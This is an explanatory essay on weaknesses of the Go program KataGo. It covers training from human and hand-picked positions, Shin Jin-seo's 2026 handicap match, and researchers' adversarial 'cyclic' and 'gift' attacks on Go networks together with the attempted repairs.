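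Go programs also sometimes fail to detect that they or their opponent can capture a very large group on the next move. The known cases are slightly unusual, but an intermediate player would judge them correctly. KataGo's code therefore counts liberties and gives the network the results. This reduces the problem but did not stop KataGo from misjudging cyclic groups.

Wu found that game-specific input features significantly speed up learning, so they can make a program stronger as well as repair a known gap. But to repair a gap this way, the developer has to know about it and be able to write an exact test for it. Such a test is possible for a ladder, where each side has one sensible move at a time, but much harder to write for an opening with many branches.

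In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the diagonally opposite side of the board. Programs rarely encounter this in training, but it usually does them little harm because games are long and an ordinary good move often breaks the symmetry. The copying player occasionally wins when no such move comes up. Wang and colleagues don't regard mirror Go as a consistent weakness.

They also constructed a position that is easy for people but difficult for KataGo. Black has several disconnected groups and can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the groups, Black connects them at once. Otherwise, Black connects any two. Eventually Black's stones surround a large white group and capture it. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40 percent of the games.

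Wang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is following the rule for a long time without a single mistake. If Black had to make ten such replies, for example, a 5 percent chance of error at each would lose about 40 percent of the games. The position looks nothing like one from a normal game, so it is better evidence of how KataGo fails than of how often.

| Gap | Why it is difficult | KataGo's remedy |
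|---|---|---|
| Ladders | Long forced line that depends on distant stones | Hand-coded ladder reading |
| Liberties of very large groups | Unusual shapes spread over much of the board | Hand-coded liberty counts |
| Complicated openings | A few unusual moves are essential | Many added variations in training |
| Mirror Go | Rare in training | No specific remedy listed |

The descriptions in Wang and colleagues' appendix draw largely on discussions with Wu, a knowledgeable developer. They cover gaps that people had already noticed, so they can't show how many others remain.

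### The flying dagger and positions from human games

A joseki is an established sequence of moves, usually in a corner, that players study because it should give both sides a fair result. Mi Yuting's flying dagger, named after a Chinese professional, is one of the most complicated. Some of its variations contain unusual moves that a player must find to avoid falling behind.

Self-play seldom reaches the deeper positions in such an opening. If a variation has 50 moves and the program chooses each one with a probability of 0.9, it completes the variation in about 0.5 percent of the games that begin it. If two of the moves are so unusual that the program plays each with a probability of only 0.01, the rate falls to less than one game in a million. KataGo's main 2019 training run had 4.2 million games. Even if every one had started with this opening, the program would have completed the variation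 only two or three times.

In 2020 Wu released networks trained partly using positions from outside their own play. According to KataGo's release note, *Experimental Neural Nets*, 5 to 10 percent of the training data came from human games and other external sources.

If a seeded game starts from the position after move 30 of a variation, the program can practise move 31 without first finding the 30 moves before it. Starting games from many positions in the same variation lets the program practise each difficult decision separately.

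A hint position also comes with a move that might be unexpectedly good. The training adds noise to that move's probability and makes the search examine the move more deeply. KataGo's usual minimum number of visits to a move is √(2*PN*), where *P* is the move's probability and *N* is the number of visits in the search. In a search of 1,000 visits, a move with a probability of 0.0001 isn't guaranteed even one visit. If the noise raised that probability to 0.1, the minimum would be about 14 visits. The search can still reject the move if the results are poor.

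A bad hint therefore mainly wastes search time and should do little lasting damage. Before KataGo trains its policy network on the visit counts, it subtracts the visits it forced on a move, unless the search showed the move to be good.

In both cases people supplied only a position or a suggestion, and KataGo found the answer through self-play. It generated every training game itself, so its policy network learned from its own search and its value network from the results of its games. This method doesn't teach KataGo to copy human mistakes, as it might have if, like AlphaGo's first policy network, it had learned to reproduce human moves. But the two copies of KataGo playing each other can still overlook the same reply.

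The aim was a much better understanding of the flying dagger. According to the release note, however, the new networks were not necessarily stronger than the previous ones and might even be slightly weaker in pure self-play. A possible reason is that they also had to learn shapes that seldom arise when KataGo plays itself. The hope was that they would handle new kinds of positions and other opponents better, but the note says this "remains to be tested".

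Even if the networks became weaker in pure self-play, the human positions might still have helped, since the benefit would appear only against an opponent who plays the flying dagger. Wu also published intermediate versions of the networks so that others could check how each new kind of external data had changed the evaluation of particular positions.

Wang and colleagues later wrote that KataGo had solved the problem of complicated openings by adding a large collection of variations, while other programs still played some of these openings poorly. This is evidence that the method can repair a known gap, but it is weaker evidence that the method reduces blind spots overall, especially since KataGo still misjudged cyclic groups in 2022.

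### Training on one very hard problem

In 2019, Wu had already tried a more concentrated version of this training on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. The task is to find the best possible score for both sides from a whole-board position. Some variations involve races to capture between huge groups, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. People have studied the problem for years and published books about it without settling the answer.

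In its account of the experiment, Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, wrote that earlier programs had almost completely failed to understand the problem. Its unusual shapes led them to miss important moves, and its fights were so precise that general knowledge of Go was not enough. Large-scale fights and unusual shapes were both known weaknesses of Go programs that could otherwise beat any human.

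Wu started with KataGo's strongest network at the time, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, and trained it for one more week on 28 GPUs. About 70 percent of the self-play games started from positions in problem 120. The other 30 percent were ordinary games, which kept the program from getting worse at normal play.

A sixth of the problem games, about 12 percent of the total, began from the problem's initial position. The rest, about 58 percent of the total, began from positions in earlier human solutions or in lines that KataGo had favored during the first few days. Variations branch as they continue, so choosing at random among all the positions would mostly have produced endgames. Wu therefore adjusted the probabilities to give each stage of the game roughly equal weight.

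KataGo received no information about which move or result human analysts thought was correct. The training adjusted White's compensation points for each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of a fair level, with a small random variation, so that losing a single point could lose the game.

During the week KataGo repeatedly found and abandoned lines that people already knew. It took until the last few days to rediscover the *guzumi*, an especially strange move that human analysts had identified as part of the main solution. By the end it could detect when a single liberty changed the outcome of a major fight. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found and appeared to find a few mistakes in their side variations.

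KataGo also proposed three new moves in the main line. In the best human solution, Black won by 3 points, while KataGo estimated that White would win by 2, or at least by 1. Part of the uncertainty arose because KataGo did not yet support Japanese scoring, which can differ by a point from the scoring it used.

The result is good evidence that practice from selected positions can repair a serious gap left by ordinary self-play. It doesn't show how much the human variations contributed, because Wu did not train a second network from the initial position alone. Such a network might have reached the same understanding more slowly, or become stuck. Jane Street's account also leaves open whether the result would replicate and whether a more general method, or one that needs less computation, could produce it.

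The trained network still misjudged parts of the problem. In some lines its score estimate was far from the result it reached after playing further, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) documents what people who had worked on the problem for years found when they examined those lines more closely.

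Joachim, one of the analysts, found a variation that ended in a triple ko, three simultaneous ko fights that can continue forever and leave the game without a result. KataGo's 2019 network did not avoid it. A volunteer trained the network further in 2020, but it remained vulnerable to a version of the same trick. After more training from that position, the 2021 network handled the fight better.

The analysts also found that players could reach one familiar sequence by making its moves in a different order. The new order had apparently come up rarely in KataGo's training, and about half of a set of self-play games that started from it contained mistakes. More search did not reliably reduce the mistakes. The analysts had to identify them by hand because KataGo's own evaluations were unreliable in those positions. After they added the games to the training data, the next network played those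 positions far better, though still not perfectly.

A network with extensive practice on one problem still made frequent mistakes when the order of moves changed slightly, which suggests limits to how far such training generalizes. After people noticed where it was wrong, further self-play corrected much of the error. This process would be much harder across the whole of Go, where analysts have no single position to concentrate on.

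The agreement of several KataGo networks also doesn't prove that White wins by two points. A network trained further from an earlier one may keep its errors, and no exact solution is available to check the networks against. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that attempts to analyze such a problem from *Igo Hatsuyōron* with AlphaZero-like programs have not been definitive.

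### Leela Zero and the games of a stronger program

Other programs can also supply training material, as ELF OpenGo did for Leela Zero, an open-source project that depended on volunteers' computers. In Facebook's 2018 tests, with 50 seconds per move, the ELF OpenGo prototype beat Leela Zero 980–18, a lead of about 700 rating points according to Tian and colleagues.

Wu thinks Leela Zero probably learned faster because of this data, though he doesn't measure the gain. He mentions the data as a caution about comparing the two projects' efficiency with KataGo's, since some of Leela Zero's progress relied on computation Facebook had already done. Leela Zero also kept training on its own games and used larger networks over time, which would have made it stronger anyway.

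Unlike KataGo's human starting positions, ELF OpenGo's games supplied training targets as well as positions. Those targets could contain ELF OpenGo's errors, including errors with ladders, which it never fully mastered.

ELF OpenGo could correct mistakes that Leela Zero made because Leela Zero was weaker or had trained for less time, but it was less likely to correct mistakes that came from the AlphaZero method they shared.

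Too little variety may also have limited ELF OpenGo's training. When Tian and colleagues continued training with a very low learning rate, the network barely improved and its strength became unstable. They suggest that successive networks may have been almost identical, so their games were too similar. If so, adding games from many versions of one program would add little variety, even though each version is a different model.

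### Shin Jin-seo's match with a two-stone handicap

Shin Jin-seo was one of the four professionals who lost to ELF OpenGo in 2018. In July 2026, when he was ranked first in the world, he beat KataGo 2–1 in a handicap match in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes it as the first official match a person had won against KataGo under this format.

Shin began each game with two black stones already on the board, an advantage of roughly 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose this handicap because he thought people could not beat AI in an even game, while three stones would favor him. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

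In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unconventional approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin estimated that the move lost KataGo about one point, but it made his month of preparation useless. He resigned after 245 moves, when KataGo was ahead by an estimated 28.8 points.

In the second game Shin limited surprises by playing a very long joseki. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) identifies it as Mi Yuting's flying dagger and attributes the choice to Shin, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* attributes the opening to KataGo. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* fits both accounts, reporting that KataGo invaded the corner and Shin then steered the game into the longer and more complicated variation.

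The sequence lasted more than 50 moves and settled about a quarter of the board. Shin played it without error, kept most of his advantage, and later won a fight in the center. He won the game by 4.5 points. Shin needed a sequence that used up space while preserving his lead, so a fair result for both sides was enough, and his win doesn't show that KataGo misjudged the flying dagger.

Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. The Korea Times puts his starting advantage at 18.5 points and his initial chance of winning at 99 percent. By those figures, KataGo gained 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, so it outplayed him in both games it lost, but not by enough to overcome the handicap.

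A win with a handicap therefore doesn't by itself reveal a blind spot. KataGo starts from a position that it correctly evaluates as losing, and it can lose without misjudging anything if its opponent makes few enough mistakes. Better evidence would be a position that KataGo evaluated as clearly winning but then lost to a particular tactic, as AlphaGo did in game four. The evidence would be stronger if the same tactic worked in other games and against a longer search. The published accounts of Shin's two wins describe no such reversal.

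Shin said KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect", because it didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. This may be a disadvantage against people. KataGo learns by playing an opponent as strong as itself, so its training does little to reward objectively worse moves that only a human would answer badly. But a program can be poor at setting traps even if it evaluates every position accurately.

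The match is also weak evidence of how often Shin would win. If he had a 30 percent chance of winning each game, he would still win at least two games out of three about 22 percent of the time. Shin said he could not be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones, and International Business Times reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with that handicap.

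Shin's preparation complicates the use of human games as an independent source of positions. He earned the nickname "Shin-telligence" because his style resembles a program's, and the professional commentator Park Jung-sang credits training with AI for much of human players' progress in the past decade. Recent professional games may therefore share more of the programs' habits, and perhaps more of their gaps, than games from before AlphaGo. Computers could not have influenced a problem from 1713.

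## The cyclic attack: how a weak player beats KataGo

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a tactic that beats KataGo from positions KataGo evaluates as almost certain wins for itself. The tactic works in most games, even when KataGo searches millions of positions per move. The program that discovered it plays ordinary Go at about the level of a human novice, and people have since learned to use the tactic themselves.

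### Training an adversary against a fixed program

In self-play, both sides improve together because one network plays both. Wang and colleagues instead trained their adversary in games against a KataGo network that never changed. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's search exploits the predictability of a fixed opponent. Search in self-play models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself would. The adversary's search instead chose KataGo's moves in simulated games by sampling from the move probabilities given by KataGo's own policy network.

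Suppose a trap has one good reply and one bad one, and KataGo's policy network gives the bad reply a 90 percent probability. An ordinary search would eventually find the good reply and reject the trap. The adversary's search sends about 90 of every 100 simulations through the bad reply, so the trap keeps a high average value and the adversary plays it.

The attack requires only the ability to give KataGo's network a position and read its output. The adversary had no access to the network's parameters, and during the game it could only place stones or pass.

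The policy network alone does not always predict what KataGo will play after a search. The researchers also tested running a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. An adversary with 600 visits facing a KataGo with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million evaluations per move, so in most experiments they modeled KataGo with its policy network alone.

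The adversary's network started with random parameters, so at first it would have lost every game against a strong KataGo and learned little. The researchers therefore used a curriculum, starting the adversary against early networks from KataGo's published training history and moving it to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they increased KataGo's visits in stages, up to 131,072 per move, and required a 75 percent win rate before each increase.

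The adversary's network was also small. Evaluating a position took about 2 percent of the computation that the strongest KataGo network needed.

### The first exploit: passing too early

The first adversary won by a scoring trick. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, placed a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo also passed, which ended the game with the adversary ahead.

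Two human players would have agreed that those few stones were dead and removed them before counting. The computer rules in the experiment remove only stones that are guaranteed to be dead, and these stayed on the board because they could still have lived if KataGo had not defended. An empty region counts for a player only if that player's stones alone border it, so a few enemy stones can make a huge area worth no points.

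This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time playing without search. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and its winning margin at 135 points on average, although one pass would end the game with KataGo losing by 86 points.

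*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit because it works only under computer scoring. It would indeed make little difference in a game against a person. But passing was a blunder under the rules KataGo was playing by. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained under these rules more often than under any others. The researchers had also switched off the settings that make it pass early for the convenience of human opponents.

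A little search was enough to prevent it. The adversary could no longer exploit KataGo once KataGo had 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness in positions called seki, where two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. Patched KataGo had to play there when it ran out of other moves. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it consistently beat the patched version but lost to the original.

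### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated the training against patched KataGo, and the new adversary learned to capture cyclic groups. The team's Go expert analyzed a typical game in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move.

The adversary played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 percent. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that a good player would consider dead. KataGo's stones surrounded it and eventually formed a closed loop. Starting at move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the loop.

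Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move that a person might find after a few months of playing Go. It played elsewhere and lost the whole loop. In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following tests.

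| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The similar results at 4,096 visits show that the attack does not depend on the patch. The figure for 10 million visits is less precise because it comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

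The attack either captures a huge group or fails badly. The game records on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, include eight games against KataGo with 10 million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

Training this adversary took about 2,223 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, or about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The true share may be lower, because the researchers' figure for KataGo is a minimum. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computation, won 94 percent of its games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary played less than 2 percent as many training games as KataGo had, but its games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so many positions in the later ones.

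The adversary relied mainly on loops from about 270 million training steps onward. Earlier, at 220 million steps, it was attacking large groups with few liberties, most of which were not loops. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could have captured. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

One of KataGo's early, much weaker networks resisted the attack on large groups better than the strongest network did. The team's expert thinks the early network did not recognize the danger either, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

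### Why more search does not close the gap

More search does help. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But an adversary that trains against deeper searches learns to set deeper traps. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, an older version of the adversary captured the loop an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In games that the final adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and reran the search with 1 billion visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

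KataGo's large search can miss a trap of only eight or nine moves because it relies on the same network, which rates the group as safe until a simulation gets close to the capture. The few simulations that reach the capture have to outweigh many evaluations from earlier positions that rate the group as safe.

More search didn't help the adversary either. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, which suggests that it wins because it has learned where KataGo goes wrong, not because it reads further ahead.

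### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) developed a similar method at DeepMind in *Approximate Exploitability*. They also trained an adversary against a fixed opponent and used the opponent's policy in the adversary's search. Their main victim was a version of AlphaZero they had trained separately. Wang and colleagues report that in Go, the adversary won 90 percent of games when this victim played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits.

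Nobody knows exactly how strong that AlphaZero was, because it never played KataGo or a person. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from its results against other programs, and their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than any human. The attack on KataGo is therefore better evidence that a program can be far stronger than people and still have such a blind spot.

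Timbers and colleagues did test their method in games where a player's true exploitability is known. In two small games, a dice game and a simplified form of poker, the adversary found between 86 and almost 100 percent of a weak player's true exploitability. In a larger poker game, it found only 69 percent for a player that matches every bet. An adversary's results can therefore understate how exploitable even a very simple player is.

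They also suggest measuring how much training an adversary needs to find a flaw, because a strong chess program with one fatal flaw is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Training the passing adversary against KataGo took 20 days on one graphics processor, and training the cyclic adversary took 2,223, so by this measure the patch helped considerably. The comparison exaggerates the gain, though, because most of the cyclic adversary's computation went into games against KataGo with search.

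### A novice in the cycle

The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games against the public during a month on the KGS Go server, where it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats top professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. This non-transitive result shows that the adversary was not simply a stronger Go player trained with less compute, since such a player would also have beaten the amateurs. The adversary had one handicap against people, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped it much.

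The result challenges an influential idea about strong play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the possible strategies in a game such as Go form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's general strength, and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is widest in the lower middle, where many styles beat one another in circles, and narrows toward perfect play, where skill decides most games.

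"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains extremely long cycles. Two players can exchange information through their early moves while either could still win. Each strategy can use a different sequence of moves as a signature, so the players can identify each other and the one meant to lose can then lose on purpose. Since each player can send at least 1,000 bits this way, Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are weak and artificial, and no person would play them. The paper also offers a hypothesis that cycles become rare among strong strategies, and supports it with experiments on nine games.

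If they are right, a program as strong as KataGo should seldom be part of a cycle. Wang and colleagues present their adversary as a counterexample, but whether it refutes the hypothesis depends on where KataGo falls within the shape.

In the formal version of the model, strategies belong to layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A strategy therefore cannot be in a lower layer than one it beats, so all members of a cycle must be in the same layer. The amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, so the attack fits the model only if KataGo is in the same layer as the amateur.

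The narrow tip could still exist, but KataGo has not reached it. Developers therefore can't treat a rating far above any human's as evidence that a program is free of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Czarnecki and colleagues had already warned that a training algorithm whose task is to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that does so. They also argued that cycles may affect such algorithms much more than people. A follow-up, *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020), confirmed the spinning-top pattern in games such as Hex but found a different relation between strength and cycles in three others, including matches among the StarCraft II agents of the AlphaStar league.

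### Attacking other Go programs

Wang and colleagues ran the adversary against two other programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. These samples are too small to show which program is more vulnerable.

A reader on the forum LessWrong argued from the low win rates that the blind spot was mainly KataGo's, but withdrew the argument after Tony Wang, the paper's lead author, replied that even 3.5 percent was far too high for such a weak player. A person who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked professional would be rated in the world's top 250, whereas the adversary lost to Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur. The adversary used the cyclic attack in the games it won.

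The attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the blind spot. Misjudging loops only hurts the opponent if it builds one and lets the adversary surround it. The adversary had learned to draw KataGo into doing this, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played another program. If Leela Zero ended up with a surrounded loop in only 7 percent of games and lost 90 percent of those, the adversary would win about 6 percent overall, even though Leela Zero misjudged loops almost every time.

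An adversary's success varies even among KataGo's own networks. Two adversaries, one trained against the strongest network and the other against an older, weaker one, each did better against the network it had trained against.

A more direct test is to show the other programs positions that contain a loop and read their evaluations. Wu did this with Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent replication of AlphaZero), and reports that all three misjudged the positions as severely as KataGo did. He expects that an adversary trained specifically against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would also win consistently.

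People have confirmed the shared weakness in games. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero with each program set to 100,000 visits per move. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against an independently run version of KataGo, which was the strongest program available there at the time.

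He then gave that program handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. Other players have used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Fine Art, a strong Chinese program.

Pelrine first places a small group as bait and waits for the program to surround it. He then surrounds the program's loop of stones while securing enough of the rest of the board that capturing the loop wins the game. Unlike the automated adversary, he can adjust this plan to a program that plays differently. His wins are therefore stronger evidence that programs share a blind spot than the adversary's win rates are that they don't.

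This blind spot is correlated, because KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all rated such loops as safe. Years of games between them might therefore never have revealed the problem, although a developer could reasonably have expected programs from different teams to expose each other's mistakes.

### Why a loop confuses the network

Wu's explanation is that the networks count the liberties of a loop several times. All these programs use convolutional networks, which have to pass information about a long group from stone to stone over many layers.

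Wu imagines a running total of liberties passing from each stone to the next. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbor and has one more liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. Other totals move east in the same way. In a group with ends, this counts each liberty once. But in a loop the totals never reach an end, so they can keep going around and adding the same liberties again.

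As a simplified example, suppose a line of 20 stones has four liberties. After enough layers, every stone has the correct total of four. If the ends are joined to make a loop and the counts travel one stone per layer for 40 layers, each stone receives counts from 40 steps in both directions. With its own, that makes 81 counts from only 20 stones, so each liberty is counted about four times. The total comes to about 16, which makes a group in danger look very safe.

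Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, notes that the same error could affect the count of a group's eyes. He believes all AlphaZero-style networks learn some wrong method of this kind, though not necessarily the same one.

To count correctly, a network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, in which a routine explores connected points without marking the ones it has visited. Such a routine works on a branching tree but goes around a loop forever. It is also shorter and needs less memory than a correct one, so training may well produce it first.

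Ordinary games provide little pressure to replace it. Wu estimates that fewer than one game in 1,000 contains a large loop that is not already safe for some other reason. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a single eye, are very common, but a few layers are enough to recognize them.

Large loops are rare in human games too. Wu says a notable case appears in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes news among Go commentators. Adding professional games to KataGo's training would therefore have provided very few examples. Those professionals would have recognized the danger easily, but their recorded moves contain almost no evidence of that ability. A developer could have drawn on it by asking people to play against KataGo or judge its evaluations, provided someone thought of building a loop.

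### Evidence for the loop hypothesis

The best evidence comes from pairs of nearly identical positions made by Wang and colleagues. In each pair, one or two stones decided whether the loop was complete, but the best moves, the safety of every group and the player in the lead stayed the same. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers then looked for the difference inside the network. Each of its main layers has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the loop was broken, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels differed between the original network and a later version trained on cyclic positions. Moving a stone in a position whose loop was already broken did not produce the board-wide change in these channels.

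The LessWrong poster who started the discussion objected that double counting could not be the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside.

Wu replied that this supports his hypothesis. KataGo copes with inner liberties when there is no large loop and fails when there is one, so he concluded that the loop must cause the failure. He had also edited many of the problem positions so that the surrounding group no longer formed a loop but the stones inside remained surrounded, and the misjudgment disappeared. With the loop intact, KataGo made the error whether most of the loop's liberties were on the inside or the outside.

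This reply is convincing that loops trigger the error, but less convincing that the error is in counting. The experiments would give the same results if the network made some other error that only loops trigger. The channels in layer 26 react to a loop, but they don't settle the question either, because Wang and colleagues caution that they may be a consequence of an error that begins earlier in the network. Wu himself says he has no direct confirmation that the network uses the faulty counting method. He gives a probability of more than 70 percent to the general explanation, that a convolutional network had too few examples of loops.

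To confirm this directly, researchers would have to find the running totals inside the network and show that changing them changes how the network evaluates the group. In the same 2023 discussion, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network thought it would not be very hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. But she had not examined the attack herself, and a group that had looked at a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

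It is also unclear whether the weakness comes from the convolutional network or from self-play. One LessWrong reader suggested that the two could reinforce each other. A network that cannot recognize loops in general might learn to avoid them in one corner of the board, lose to loops in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. Training would then repeat this cycle, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, because the network can't learn the general solution that would end it.

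Later experiments changed each of these factors. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked KataGo networks that had been trained on cyclic positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network with transformer blocks, which can connect distant points directly.

### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The LessWrong post argued that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. Several readers objected that the winning strategy was found by a program that had used a large amount of computation to study KataGo, not by people. One reader compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, and thought it borderline whether a person using the result would really be beating Carlsen.

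Another reader replied that anyone preparing for a match against Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use whatever it found. Chess players do prepare this way. But Carlsen could change his openings after a loss, while a fixed KataGo network will keep losing to the same attack. Pelrine also didn't need a computer during his games and could win with a general plan instead of a memorized sequence of moves.

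Gleave and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman. In their view, a program can play better than the best professionals in ordinary games but worse than an amateur in certain positions.

The claim that KataGo is superhuman also relies on an indirect estimate. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move and that, at 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above that of the top-ranked human. They infer this from results comparing KataGo with ELF OpenGo, and ELF OpenGo with the four professionals it beat in 2018. This inference assumes that strength is transitive, which is not true for the cyclic adversary.

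The estimate is still reasonable for ordinary games, since none of the players in the chain was trying to exploit a known flaw. KataGo is superhuman in those games. But its rating predicts very little about a game against someone who knows the cyclic attack. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97 percent of games, yet Pelrine won 14 of 15 against a version of KataGo and then beat it with a nine-stone handicap.

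## Three attempts to close KataGo's gap

Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the team that had found the attack later tested his repair and two defences of its own. All three defended programs beat the original adversary in nearly every game but lost most of their games to a new adversary trained to beat them.

Tseng and colleagues define a robust program by three criteria that go beyond resisting one known attack. It shouldn't lose a game that a person of ordinary skill could save by taking over for a few moves. Exploiting it should take a lot of computation, and it should correct its mistakes quickly when it has more time to search. The computation needed has an upper limit, because repeating the program's entire training produces an equal opponent that wins half the games. An adversary is therefore evidence of a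 weakness only if training it takes much less computation than that.

Cyclic games are easy for a person. The adversary's stones inside the loop have few liberties and no way out, so the defender can capture them before the loop is in danger.

### Starting KataGo's games from loops

To repair KataGo, Wu at first seeded 0.08 percent of its self-play games with handwritten positions based on the adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other kinds of loops that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. As with the flying dagger, people supplied only the starting positions.

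Wu estimates that fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000 contains a large loop at risk, so the 0.08 percent share gave KataGo at least 80 percent more games with such loops. That share is still far smaller than the 14 percent of games that KataGo starts from unusual positions of all kinds, or the 70 percent that Wu once devoted to a single problem from *Igo Hatsuyōron*.

The repair worked against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it, whereas the 2022 network had lost every such game. The December 2023 network never lost to it.

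Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks. Its win rate against the December network rose from 0 to 92 percent. The adversary won fewer games when KataGo searched more deeply, 65 percent at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536.

The seeded games made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary had varied the arrangement of stones inside the loop, but the retrained one used almost the same arrangement every time. The researchers suspect that the retrained adversary had fewer ways left to win. Pelrine found its attack difficult to copy and needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits.

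In the game he finally won, his last threat against the loop also threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, suggests that this helped hide the danger, because capturing the tail was a natural move even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the loop.

### The gift attack

Hoping to find a different attack, the researchers trained another adversary against the December network, starting from an early version that had not yet learned to attack loops. After training with about 6 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits with an attack that involves no loop.

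The attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would repeat an earlier whole-board position. Suppose White has one stone inside the area of a dead black group. White adds a second stone next to it, and Black captures both with a single stone. White would normally capture that stone at once, but this would recreate the position from before White added the second stone, so superko forbids it. Black uses the extra turn to make a second eye, and the group lives. White gained nothing by adding the second stone, so the researchers call it a gift.

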